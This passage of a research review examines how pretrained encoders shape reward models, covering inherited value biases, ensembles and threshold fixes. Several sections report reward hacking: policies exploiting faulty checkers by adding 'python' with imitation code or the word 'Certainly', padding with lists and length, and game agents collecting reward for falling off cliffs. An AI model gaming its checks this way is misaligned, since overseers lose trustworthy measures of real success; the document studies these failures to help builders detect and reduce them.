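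With the pretrained encoder, the agent learned faster on all three image tasks. In a successful recording of the drawer task, the assigned rewards rose steadily toward the end with pretraining but showed no clear trend without it. Even with pretraining, the agent failed on almost every task when the researchers removed the bonus for unfamiliar states. The rewards came from the simulator, so the result does not show how many expert labels the encoder would save.

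### Frozen encoders that did worse than no pretraining

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider et al., 2024) found that pretraining did not help. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model that predicts future states and rewards, and uses these predictions to improve its behavior. The researchers replaced most of the image encoder in two leading methods, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, with a frozen pretrained encoder followed by a trained linear layer. The pretrained encoders included CLIP, VIP, R3M and DINOv2, which is an earlier version of the image model used in *Rewarding DINO*.

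The experiments covered ten tasks, including walking, robot manipulation and picking up objects in a set of rooms. Agents trained for 3 to 5 million steps with the true reward. In most cases, agents that learned their encoder from scratch needed no more experience than those with pretrained encoders. The agents with encoders learned from scratch also did better on average with colors, sizes or objects that had not appeared in training, where broad pretraining should have helped most.

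To find out why, Schneider and colleagues examined the world models on another task, swinging up a pendulum. They ran the models on 200 recorded episodes and added up the errors. Agents with pretrained encoders predicted the next state about as well as the others, but their reward predictions generally accumulated more error. Across encoders, larger reward errors went with worse task performance (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state had little relation to it (−0.22). There were exceptions, such as an encoder pretrained to divide images into regions, which had low reward error but still led to poor policies.

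Each model predicted its own features, so comparing their state prediction errors can be misleading. If an encoder leaves out the pendulum's exact angle, its model can have a low error without predicting that angle. Reward errors don't have this problem, since every model predicted the same rewards.

### Explaining the conflict

The most obvious difference from the preference experiments is the amount of reward information. Schneider and colleagues' agents received a reward at every step and were first tested after 50,000 steps, when they already had a thousand times as many reward values as REED had comparisons in its smallest test. The theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues predicts that an imperfect frozen encoder should lose its advantage with that much data. The negative result is therefore compatible with large savings at 50 labels, but it does not demonstrate them.

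An agent with plentiful rewards can manage without pretraining, but that doesn't explain why a frozen encoder would do worse with the same rewards. The frozen features must also have been unsuitable in some way.

The pretrained encoders may have been unsuitable partly because the tasks' images were unfamiliar to them. Photographs and videos of people look very different from the simple figures in the walking tasks, where the encoders did especially badly. Several of the encoders had learned from images of object manipulation, and results on the robot tasks were somewhat better. But unfamiliar images cannot be the whole explanation, because Schneider and colleagues also pretrained autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, on images from the tasks themselves, and these too did worse than learning from scratch.

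Lost detail fits more of the evidence. An autoencoder can reconstruct most of an image well but blur a thin pole, because the pole covers few pixels. If the reward depends on the pole's angle, the frozen encoder has discarded information needed to predict the reward. The larger reward errors are consistent with this, as is the finding that replacing the linear layer after the encoder with several nonlinear ones made almost no difference, since no later layer can recover missing information. However, the researchers measured reward error on only one task, and they also suspect another cause. Model-based agents train their world model and their policy for different goals, which may make it harder to adapt to features that are already fixed.

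The experiments with positive and negative results also differ in whether the encoder was frozen. REED and the meta-learned predictor both adapted their encoders to the new task, and Li and colleagues used theirs only as a starting point. Jelley and colleagues' features came from an agent trained on the same game. The positive results therefore support encoders that have learned from the task or closely related ones, while the negative results concern frozen encoders. None of these experiments separated the effect of freezing from that of the number of rewards, which would require testing the same encoder, both frozen and trainable, on dozens to millions of rewards.

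A builder with a simulator can check for lost detail without an expert. The simulator provides quantities such as the pole's angle or the cup's height, so the builder can train a small head to predict them from the frozen features. If the head still makes large errors after thousands of examples, the expert's 40 labels won't recover that detail either, and the encoder needs further training.

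## Audits of preferences inherited from the base model

Besides leaving out details, a pretrained encoder can introduce preferences that do not come from the expert's labels. These are hard to notice because a predictor that has them may still order every labeled pair correctly. Researchers look for them by comparing reward models built on different base models (the language models that supply the encoder). If two reward models were trained on the same labels in the same way but rank answers differently, the difference cannot come from the labels.

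### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question about values, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That takes about 128,000 scores for a model from Meta's Llama 3 family and 256,000 for one from Google's Gemma family. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking, so researchers don't have to guess which answers to test. The method doesn't extend to longer answers, since a Llama model has about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

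The researchers applied the search to ten released reward models with high scores on RewardBench. The same developer had trained two of these on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest rewards to variants of "love", while the Llama model ranked "freedom" highest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these low scores come from the preference data, because such words appear disproportionately in responses that people rejected.

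The statistical evidence for an effect of the base model was weaker than this example suggests. On its own, sharing a base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. But most of that effect disappeared once the analysis included the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, and the remaining effect did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10).

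### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with more questions and a fixed list of words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. These are agency, which covers individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion, which covers relationships and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

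The audit covered ten released reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each scored 263 words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the questions about the worst thing, which rules out the simple explanation that one family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

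The two families' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen result from the higher family would exceed one from the lower family about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which matter most to a policy that optimizes the reward. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

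A second dictionary covered five moral themes. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score those words in general rather than what they treat as good.

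### Tracing the gap to word probabilities

If the gap comes from the base models, it should already exist before any reward training. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma the communion words, and the order again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions and in those with only language pretraining.

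They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In the ideal form of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β, training on a reward r turns a model with probabilities π₁ into one with probabilities

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the question, y is the answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

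r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + a constant for each question

This works for almost any two models, even if neither came from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, r is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

The raw formula gives too much weight to answers that neither model would produce. Suppose Gemma gives "freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 20%. The log ratio is log 4, or 1.4. A meaningless token with probabilities of 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 9.2 and would rank far above "freedom". The researchers solved this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In this example, "freedom" scores 0.17 and the meaningless token almost zero. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, the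 measure ranked all ten words at the top.

Among about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion weights with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. The gap therefore isn't limited to small models. However, the 21 results aren't independent, because each model appears in several pairs, and they cover only two words and one question.

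### Training on identical comparisons

Comparing the released models cannot show how much of their difference comes from the base model, because their developers also used different preference data and training methods. Size is a particular problem, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The word probabilities make the base model a likely source of the difference, but they don't show how much of its preference remains after reward training.

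Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and one from that of Llama 3.2 3B. Both models in a pair used the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and rank-32 LoRA settings. One pair trained on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork. Others trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

The Llama-based model again ranked agency words higher, while the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and then narrowed. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". The rankings settled after about a third of the training, and some of the gap remained until the end.

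Adding new comparisons narrowed the gap between the two models more than training longer on the same data. The gap left at the end of training shrank as the dataset grew, though it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to make it small. So an inherited preference, unlike approximation error, can fade with more labels. The results were similar for comparisons from Skywork and Unified-Feedback.

That figure does not hold for every base model. In an additional experiment, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the others had not narrowed after training on 106,000 comparisons from Skywork.

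Training methods may matter too. Two released models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, were trained with the hidden-state regularization that saved so many labels on Unified-Feedback, yet they still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The regularization could be the cause, because a penalty that keeps the encoder a working language model might also preserve that model's preferences. This explanation is untested, because Christian and colleagues did not train matching models on the same data without the penalty. If it is right, builders would have to trade off saving labels against removing inherited preferences.

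The controlled runs show that the base model affects the ranking, since nothing else of substance differed within a pair. The estimate of 100,000 is much less certain because it comes from one question, two kinds of value and two small models. LoRA also limited how far the encoder could change, so full fine-tuning might have closed the gap sooner.

### Preference or error

When two reward models rank the same responses differently, at least one has a preference the labels did not determine. The difference doesn't show which ranking is better, and some questions, such as whether freedom or love is the greatest thing, have no correct answer. Even when two models produce the same ranking, it can differ from the preferences of the people who gave the labels.

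In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the models' agreement with the users averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 among the models. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a somewhat different question.

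Most of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, which is a clearer error because a word's frequency should not affect whether it names the worst thing ever. After correcting for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was still significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing, but in only two when it asked for the best. The researchers suspect that the base models' word probabilities leak into the rewards.

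One-word answers also may not represent a reward model's behavior well, because the people who provide its training data mostly compare full responses. The 2025 study used an approximate search to find longer answers with very high or low rewards and saw similar patterns, but it did not formally test them. No one has shown that a Llama-based reward model would score a full paragraph of advice about ambition above one about friendship. The 54 questions are also close paraphrases, such as "the best thing ever" and "the greatest thing of all time", so they are in effect only two questions.

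Comparing base models also misses any preference they share. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven released reward models with opinion survey answers from Americans in 60 demographic groups. Overall similarity to the survey answers varied mainly by model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely the same across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education. This shared pattern could come from similar pretraining text or similar preference data, and the audit does not separate the two.

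### Separating the base model from the labels

A reward model can also learn a bias from its labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for this in four reward models trained on the Skywork data. It measures how often the preferred response in the data has a given feature, then adds that feature to responses and compares the models' choices with people's. A model can turn a slight tendency in the labels into a strong preference.

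Another approach is to compare models that share a base but not their labels, and models that share their labels but not a base. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models, three of which allow both comparisons:

| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Confidence matched correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
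| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

The first column of results shows how often the model changed to a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. The second shows the correlation between whether the model's choices were correct and the stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") that it rewarded most.

Changing the base model while keeping Skywork's training shifted agreement with the user by 7 percentage points, while changing the preference training and keeping Llama shifted it by 27. For confidence, the base model mattered more. With only three models, this is at best suggestive evidence that the main source can differ from one bias to another.

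Experiments on chatbots mostly suggest that their biases come from the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two language models on each of two sets of instruction data, repeating each combination three times. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. The results clustered more clearly by base model (0.10) than by instruction data (0.03), though both groupings were loose on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. The same pattern appeared in a second pair of models that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

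Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how chatbots balance honesty and kindness when, for example, someone asks about a bad cake. They combined two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The data shifted the balance, but differences between the base models mostly remained. The exception was a measure of whether the speaker wants to appear informative or kind, which converged to about 0.7 in all four combinations that used reinforcement learning, possibly because those four had the same reward model.

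One result suggests that chatbots can have different preferences despite sharing a base model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1, which have the same base weights. Their preferences over 15 outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05, while Llama's correlation with three unrelated models was 0.57 to 0.60. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, and its correlation with every other model was also low, so this is weak evidence that later training erased what the two had in common.

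### What this implies for small label sets

The smallest training set in the controlled runs had 13,000 comparisons, 325 times an expert's 40 labels, so the effect of using only 40 has to be inferred. The gap was larger with fewer comparisons, so 40 labels would probably leave inherited preferences largely in place. Few builders could remove these preferences by adding labels, because collecting 100,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each would take over 800 hours.

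The number of labels may matter less than what they compare. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced the stances chatbots took on topics such as immigration. Training on standard preference data usually changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built comparisons with a clear difference in values, training could change the stances. This agrees with the theory of Zhu and colleagues, in which a model cannot learn how bad it is to crack a cup from comparisons between two cracked cups. A few dozen pairs chosen to differ in a suspect quality might therefore change an inherited preference more than thousands of ordinary pairs would, although no one has tested this in reward models.

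If the builder already knows which quality is a problem, it may be possible to remove it without the expert. Fein and colleagues take pairs of responses that differ mainly in one respect, such as length, and average the difference in their feature vectors to get a direction p of length 1. They then replace each feature vector h with

h − (p·h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. With directions fitted on 293 prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five models. It worked less well for agreement with users, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

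To find unknown preferences, the owner of the cup robot could train one head on each of two unrelated encoders, using the same 40 labels, and score the other 960 episodes with both. If the two predictors rank an episode very differently, the labels don't determine its rank, so it is a good episode for the expert to judge next. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that both encoders share.

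## Experiments on what inherited errors do to the trained policy

An inherited preference does harm if it changes what a policy learns to do. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they saw from a shared collection. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same labels with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

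The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At a size of 3 billion weights, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But the models often disagreed about which response was best. The table shows the percentage of the time that two models chose the same response out of 16. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

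| Task | Weights | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every size, even though they had learned from the same labels.

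Models with the same pretraining seed also tended to overrate the same responses. When a model with 3 billion weights chose the best of 16 summaries, it gave its choices an average reward of 2.45. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave these summaries 2.26, and models with different seeds gave them 2.02. The gap was 0.43 with different seeds but only 0.19 with the same seed, so a comparison among models with the same seed would miss more than half of the measured overrating. Across the three model sizes and two tasks, it would miss 41% to 73%. The true overrating could be larger, since all the models learned from the same labels and the same kind of text.

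If a builder checks one reward model with another that started from the same pretrained model, the second will miss many of the first one's errors. This problem gets worse when the reward model selects from more candidates. For summaries, the gap between the selecting model's ratings and those of models with other seeds grew from 0.15 with two candidates to 0.53 with 64. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs also diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

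### Averaging across pretraining seeds

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed and one whose members also differed in pretraining seed. They also tried the median and minimum of the five scores. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, which would distort a median or minimum, so they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

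A larger T5 reward model scored the results. When single reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, the selected summary scored higher than one from the original policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the pretraining ensemble. Averaging across pretraining seeds reduced losses to the original policy by about a third compared with single reward models. For assistant replies, the gain was smaller, from 77.9% to 81.6%.

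The benefit was largest when small reward models faced strong optimization. The next table shows the average reward of assistant policies trained on reward models with 220 million weights, as judged by the larger model:

| Source of reward | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.51 | 1.22 |

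With the stronger penalty, the choice between a single model, a fine-tuning ensemble and a pretraining ensemble made little difference. With the weaker penalty, the policies trained on a single model or a fine-tuning ensemble became much worse, while the pretraining ensemble prevented most of the damage. With 3 billion weights and the weaker penalty, the three scores were close again, at 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55.

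The larger reward model learned from the same preference data, so it may have rated these policies too highly. A separate AI judge that was not trained on those data also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

Averaging an ensemble's rewards cannot remove an error that every member makes. Policies trained for helpfulness began to write about half of their answers as lists, and the pretraining ensemble rewarded this, as did most of its members. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor lists. The cause could be the text that all five copies learned from, or some other feature that lists share with good answers. In summarization, the summaries and the passages they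 copied from the source both doubled in length. The preference data slightly favored length and copying, so this error came at least partly from the labels.

Most builders can't afford five pretraining runs and would have to combine models from different developers instead, but those models may also share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, includes a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

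### Changing the base model

Builders usually choose between reward models that differ by much more than a random seed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same chatbot, a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion weights, separately with each of 17 reward models. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models that started from a Tulu model and were trained on similar prompts mostly raised this to around 60, even though their own accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%.

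Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse as training rewards, including some with top scores on RewardBench 2. They did not have this problem in best-of-16 selection, where benchmark scores correlated strongly with results (0.87 across 113 reward models). A reward model can therefore work well for selecting among a policy's current outputs and still work poorly for training the policy.

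Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. However, the Tulu and Llama Instruct models share their original language pretraining and differ in their later training, so the original pretraining alone cannot explain the drop. The 17 reward models also differed in preference data and training settings, so the experiment did not hold the labels fixed. A shared lineage is not always necessary either, since T5 reward models successfully trained a chatbot from a different family, PaLM 2, in the assistant experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

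The comparison of DiT-Reward with HPSv3 is closer to a controlled test because both reward models learned from the same preference data. The image generators trained with them failed in different ways, but the reward models also differed in design.

For text, the value gaps between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would suit such a test. Christian and colleagues have released the pairs of reward models they trained on identical comparisons. Someone could train a chatbot with each reward model in a pair and check whether the two chatbots' advice differs.

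### False rewards and missing rewards

Inherited errors can reward a failure or withhold reward from a success. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied which error does more harm when an agent follows written instructions in a video game. The reward was the similarity between CLIP's features for the agent's recent behavior and those for the current instruction. The researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on expert play, with about 80,000 labeled pairs for two of the games and 300 for the third, Montezuma's Revenge.

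They then tested the reward model on pairs altered so that the behavior no longer matched the instruction. They played recordings backward, changed "do" to "do not", swapped the order of two steps, or cut one step out. The reward model still gave many of these pairs high scores, even though it had been trained on similar pairs as examples of failure. One likely cause is that CLIP's features contain little information about order or negation. If so, the reward model inherited this error from CLIP, and training on thousands of labels did not remove it.

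The errors carried over to the policies. In all three games, agents trained with the CLIP reward scored lower than agents that received only the game's own rare rewards. In a navigation game, two versions of the CLIP reward led to scores of 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 without it. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. In one game, agents did badly even though 98% of the pairs that the reward model accepted on held-out data were correct.

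Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with simulated reward models that read the agent's position from the game, in order to separate the two kinds of error. The agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and most also received an exploration bonus. "Learning" in the table is the area under the reward curve, so a higher number means faster learning.

| Exploration bonus | Instruction reward | Learning | Reached the exit |
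|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Yes | None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Yes | Small rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Yes | Rewards for steps done in the wrong order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| No | Correct | 0.287 | 100% |
| No | None | – | 0% |

With the exploration bonus, leaving out every instruction reward slowed learning only slightly, but false rewards slowed it a lot. When the agent could earn the reward for the last instruction without following the earlier ones, it kept walking toward a locked door without the key. Without the bonus, agents never reached the exit unless they had the instruction reward (last two rows), so missing rewards do little harm only if something else leads the agent to success.

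### Why a policy finds the false rewards

Suppose the cup robot puts the cup on the shelf in 10% of attempts, leaves it balanced on the edge in 30%, and drops it in the rest. A simple policy might have one adjustable weight for each outcome. Training then pushes each weight in proportion to

probability of the outcome × (its reward − average reward)

With correct rewards, the push toward the shelf is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. If the predictor misses half of the successes, the push falls to 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.045. The robot learns half as fast at first, but still in the right direction. If the predictor instead rewards every cup left on the edge, the average reward is 0.4. The push is 0.06 toward the shelf and 0.18 toward the edge, because the robot already reaches the edge more often. As training makes it reach the edge even more often, it collects more false rewards.

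Huang and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. They can bound the harm a reward does if it never overstates how promising a situation is. A single overestimate can break the condition for this bound, because the policy may seek out the overrated situations. Losing the bound does not prove that false rewards always do more harm.

Random errors, in fact, show little asymmetry. If a predictor accepts a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes at random, the average reward for a success exceeds that for a failure by

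1 − a − b

In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered a language model's average accuracy on math problems from 48.4% to 47.8%, while accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports mixed results for code. With error rates of 50% and 5%, false acceptances did slightly more harm than false rejections, but with 50% and 15%, false rejections did more. Most of these results come from single runs, and the paper draws no general conclusion about which error is worse.

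Systematic errors are different because a policy can learn to reproduce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberately added faults. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched to another format and eventually learned almost as well. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy in that case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi.

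The initial rate of false acceptances did not predict the damage. The rate could start very low, because the models rarely used the word, and rise as they learned that the word earned reward. Some systematic false rewards do little damage. Gupta and Joshi also list an experiment with incomplete software tests in which false acceptances raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed performance on new problems.

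Inherited errors are systematic by definition, so the most dangerous ones reward something the policy can easily do more often, such as writing lists or leaving a cup on the edge. An error that depends on the room's lighting should do less harm, since the robot cannot change the lighting.

### A stricter threshold for success

A builder can reduce false rewards by requiring more confidence before counting an episode as a success. Huang and colleagues set a threshold that about 90% of known successes would pass, and gave the reward only once per instruction. In the navigation game, these changes raised the score of one version of the CLIP reward from 12.4 to 31.2. Subtracting how often an instruction was rewarded raised it further, to 37.5. In a survival game, the same subtraction lowered the score, because the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking water.

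These gains are measured against a harmful reward. An exploration bonus alone scored 55.5 in the navigation game, and adding the corrected reward raised this only to 57.7. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination was clearly better than the bonus alone (0.267 versus 0.174), but in the survival game it was much worse (11.0 versus 19.7).

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a threshold with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on success labels from the robot's own attempts, 50 for each of five kinds of task. This model then classified thousands of episodes generated by a world model, and the policy trained on the episodes classified as successes.

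Guo and colleagues checked the reward model against 40 episodes they had labeled by hand. When the model answered yes or no directly, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes, so about a third of the episodes it accepted were failures. They then counted an episode as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced false positives.

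Forty labels can reveal a serious problem but can't show that it has gone away. With 8 errors in 18 failures, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 66%. Even if a threshold rejected all 18 failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 15%.

Two rounds of training raised the policy's average success rate from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on its successful real attempts. This shows that the whole system worked, but Guo and colleagues did not report results for a policy trained without the threshold, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the threshold.

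A threshold also can't correct a high-confidence mistake. Raising it helps if real successes tend to score higher than false ones. If the predictor gives a cup on the edge the same score as a cup on the shelf, a stricter threshold rejects both or neither.

### Labeling the policy's high-scoring failures

An expert can find the predictor's confident mistakes by judging the episodes it scores highest. Suppose the predictor accepts 100 of the cup robot's 960 unlabeled episodes, and 20 of those 100 are failures. On average, an expert will find fewer than one of these 20 by judging 40 of the 960 episodes at random, but about eight by judging 40 of the accepted ones.

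These labels also contain information the original ones may lack. Comparing a false success with a real one makes the predictor learn the difference between them, such as how far the cup is from the edge.

The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but indirect. Retraining a reward head on verified errors made by the models it scored reduced the number of captions with missing objects, although the head's benchmark accuracy fell. Luo and colleagues collected extra images of the cases their robot classifiers got wrong, but did not measure how much this helped.

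*VLAW* reports a before-and-after comparison for its world model, not its reward model. After training only on expert demonstrations, the world model predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. Adding the policy's own attempts, including its failures, reduced this to 1 of 20, while missed successes rose from 2 of 30 to 4 of 30. Some of the improvement may come from having more data, since the researchers did not test adding the same number of expert demonstrations instead. None of these experiments compared high-scoring failures with an equal number of randomly chosen episodes, which would show how many labels the method saves.

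The expert should also spread the labels across training, because a predictor's errors change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Labels collected before training would not have revealed this decline.

A few labels should still go to episodes with low scores, because labeling only accepted episodes cannot reveal successes that the predictor rejects. If the predictor rejects every success, the policy has nothing correct to learn from.
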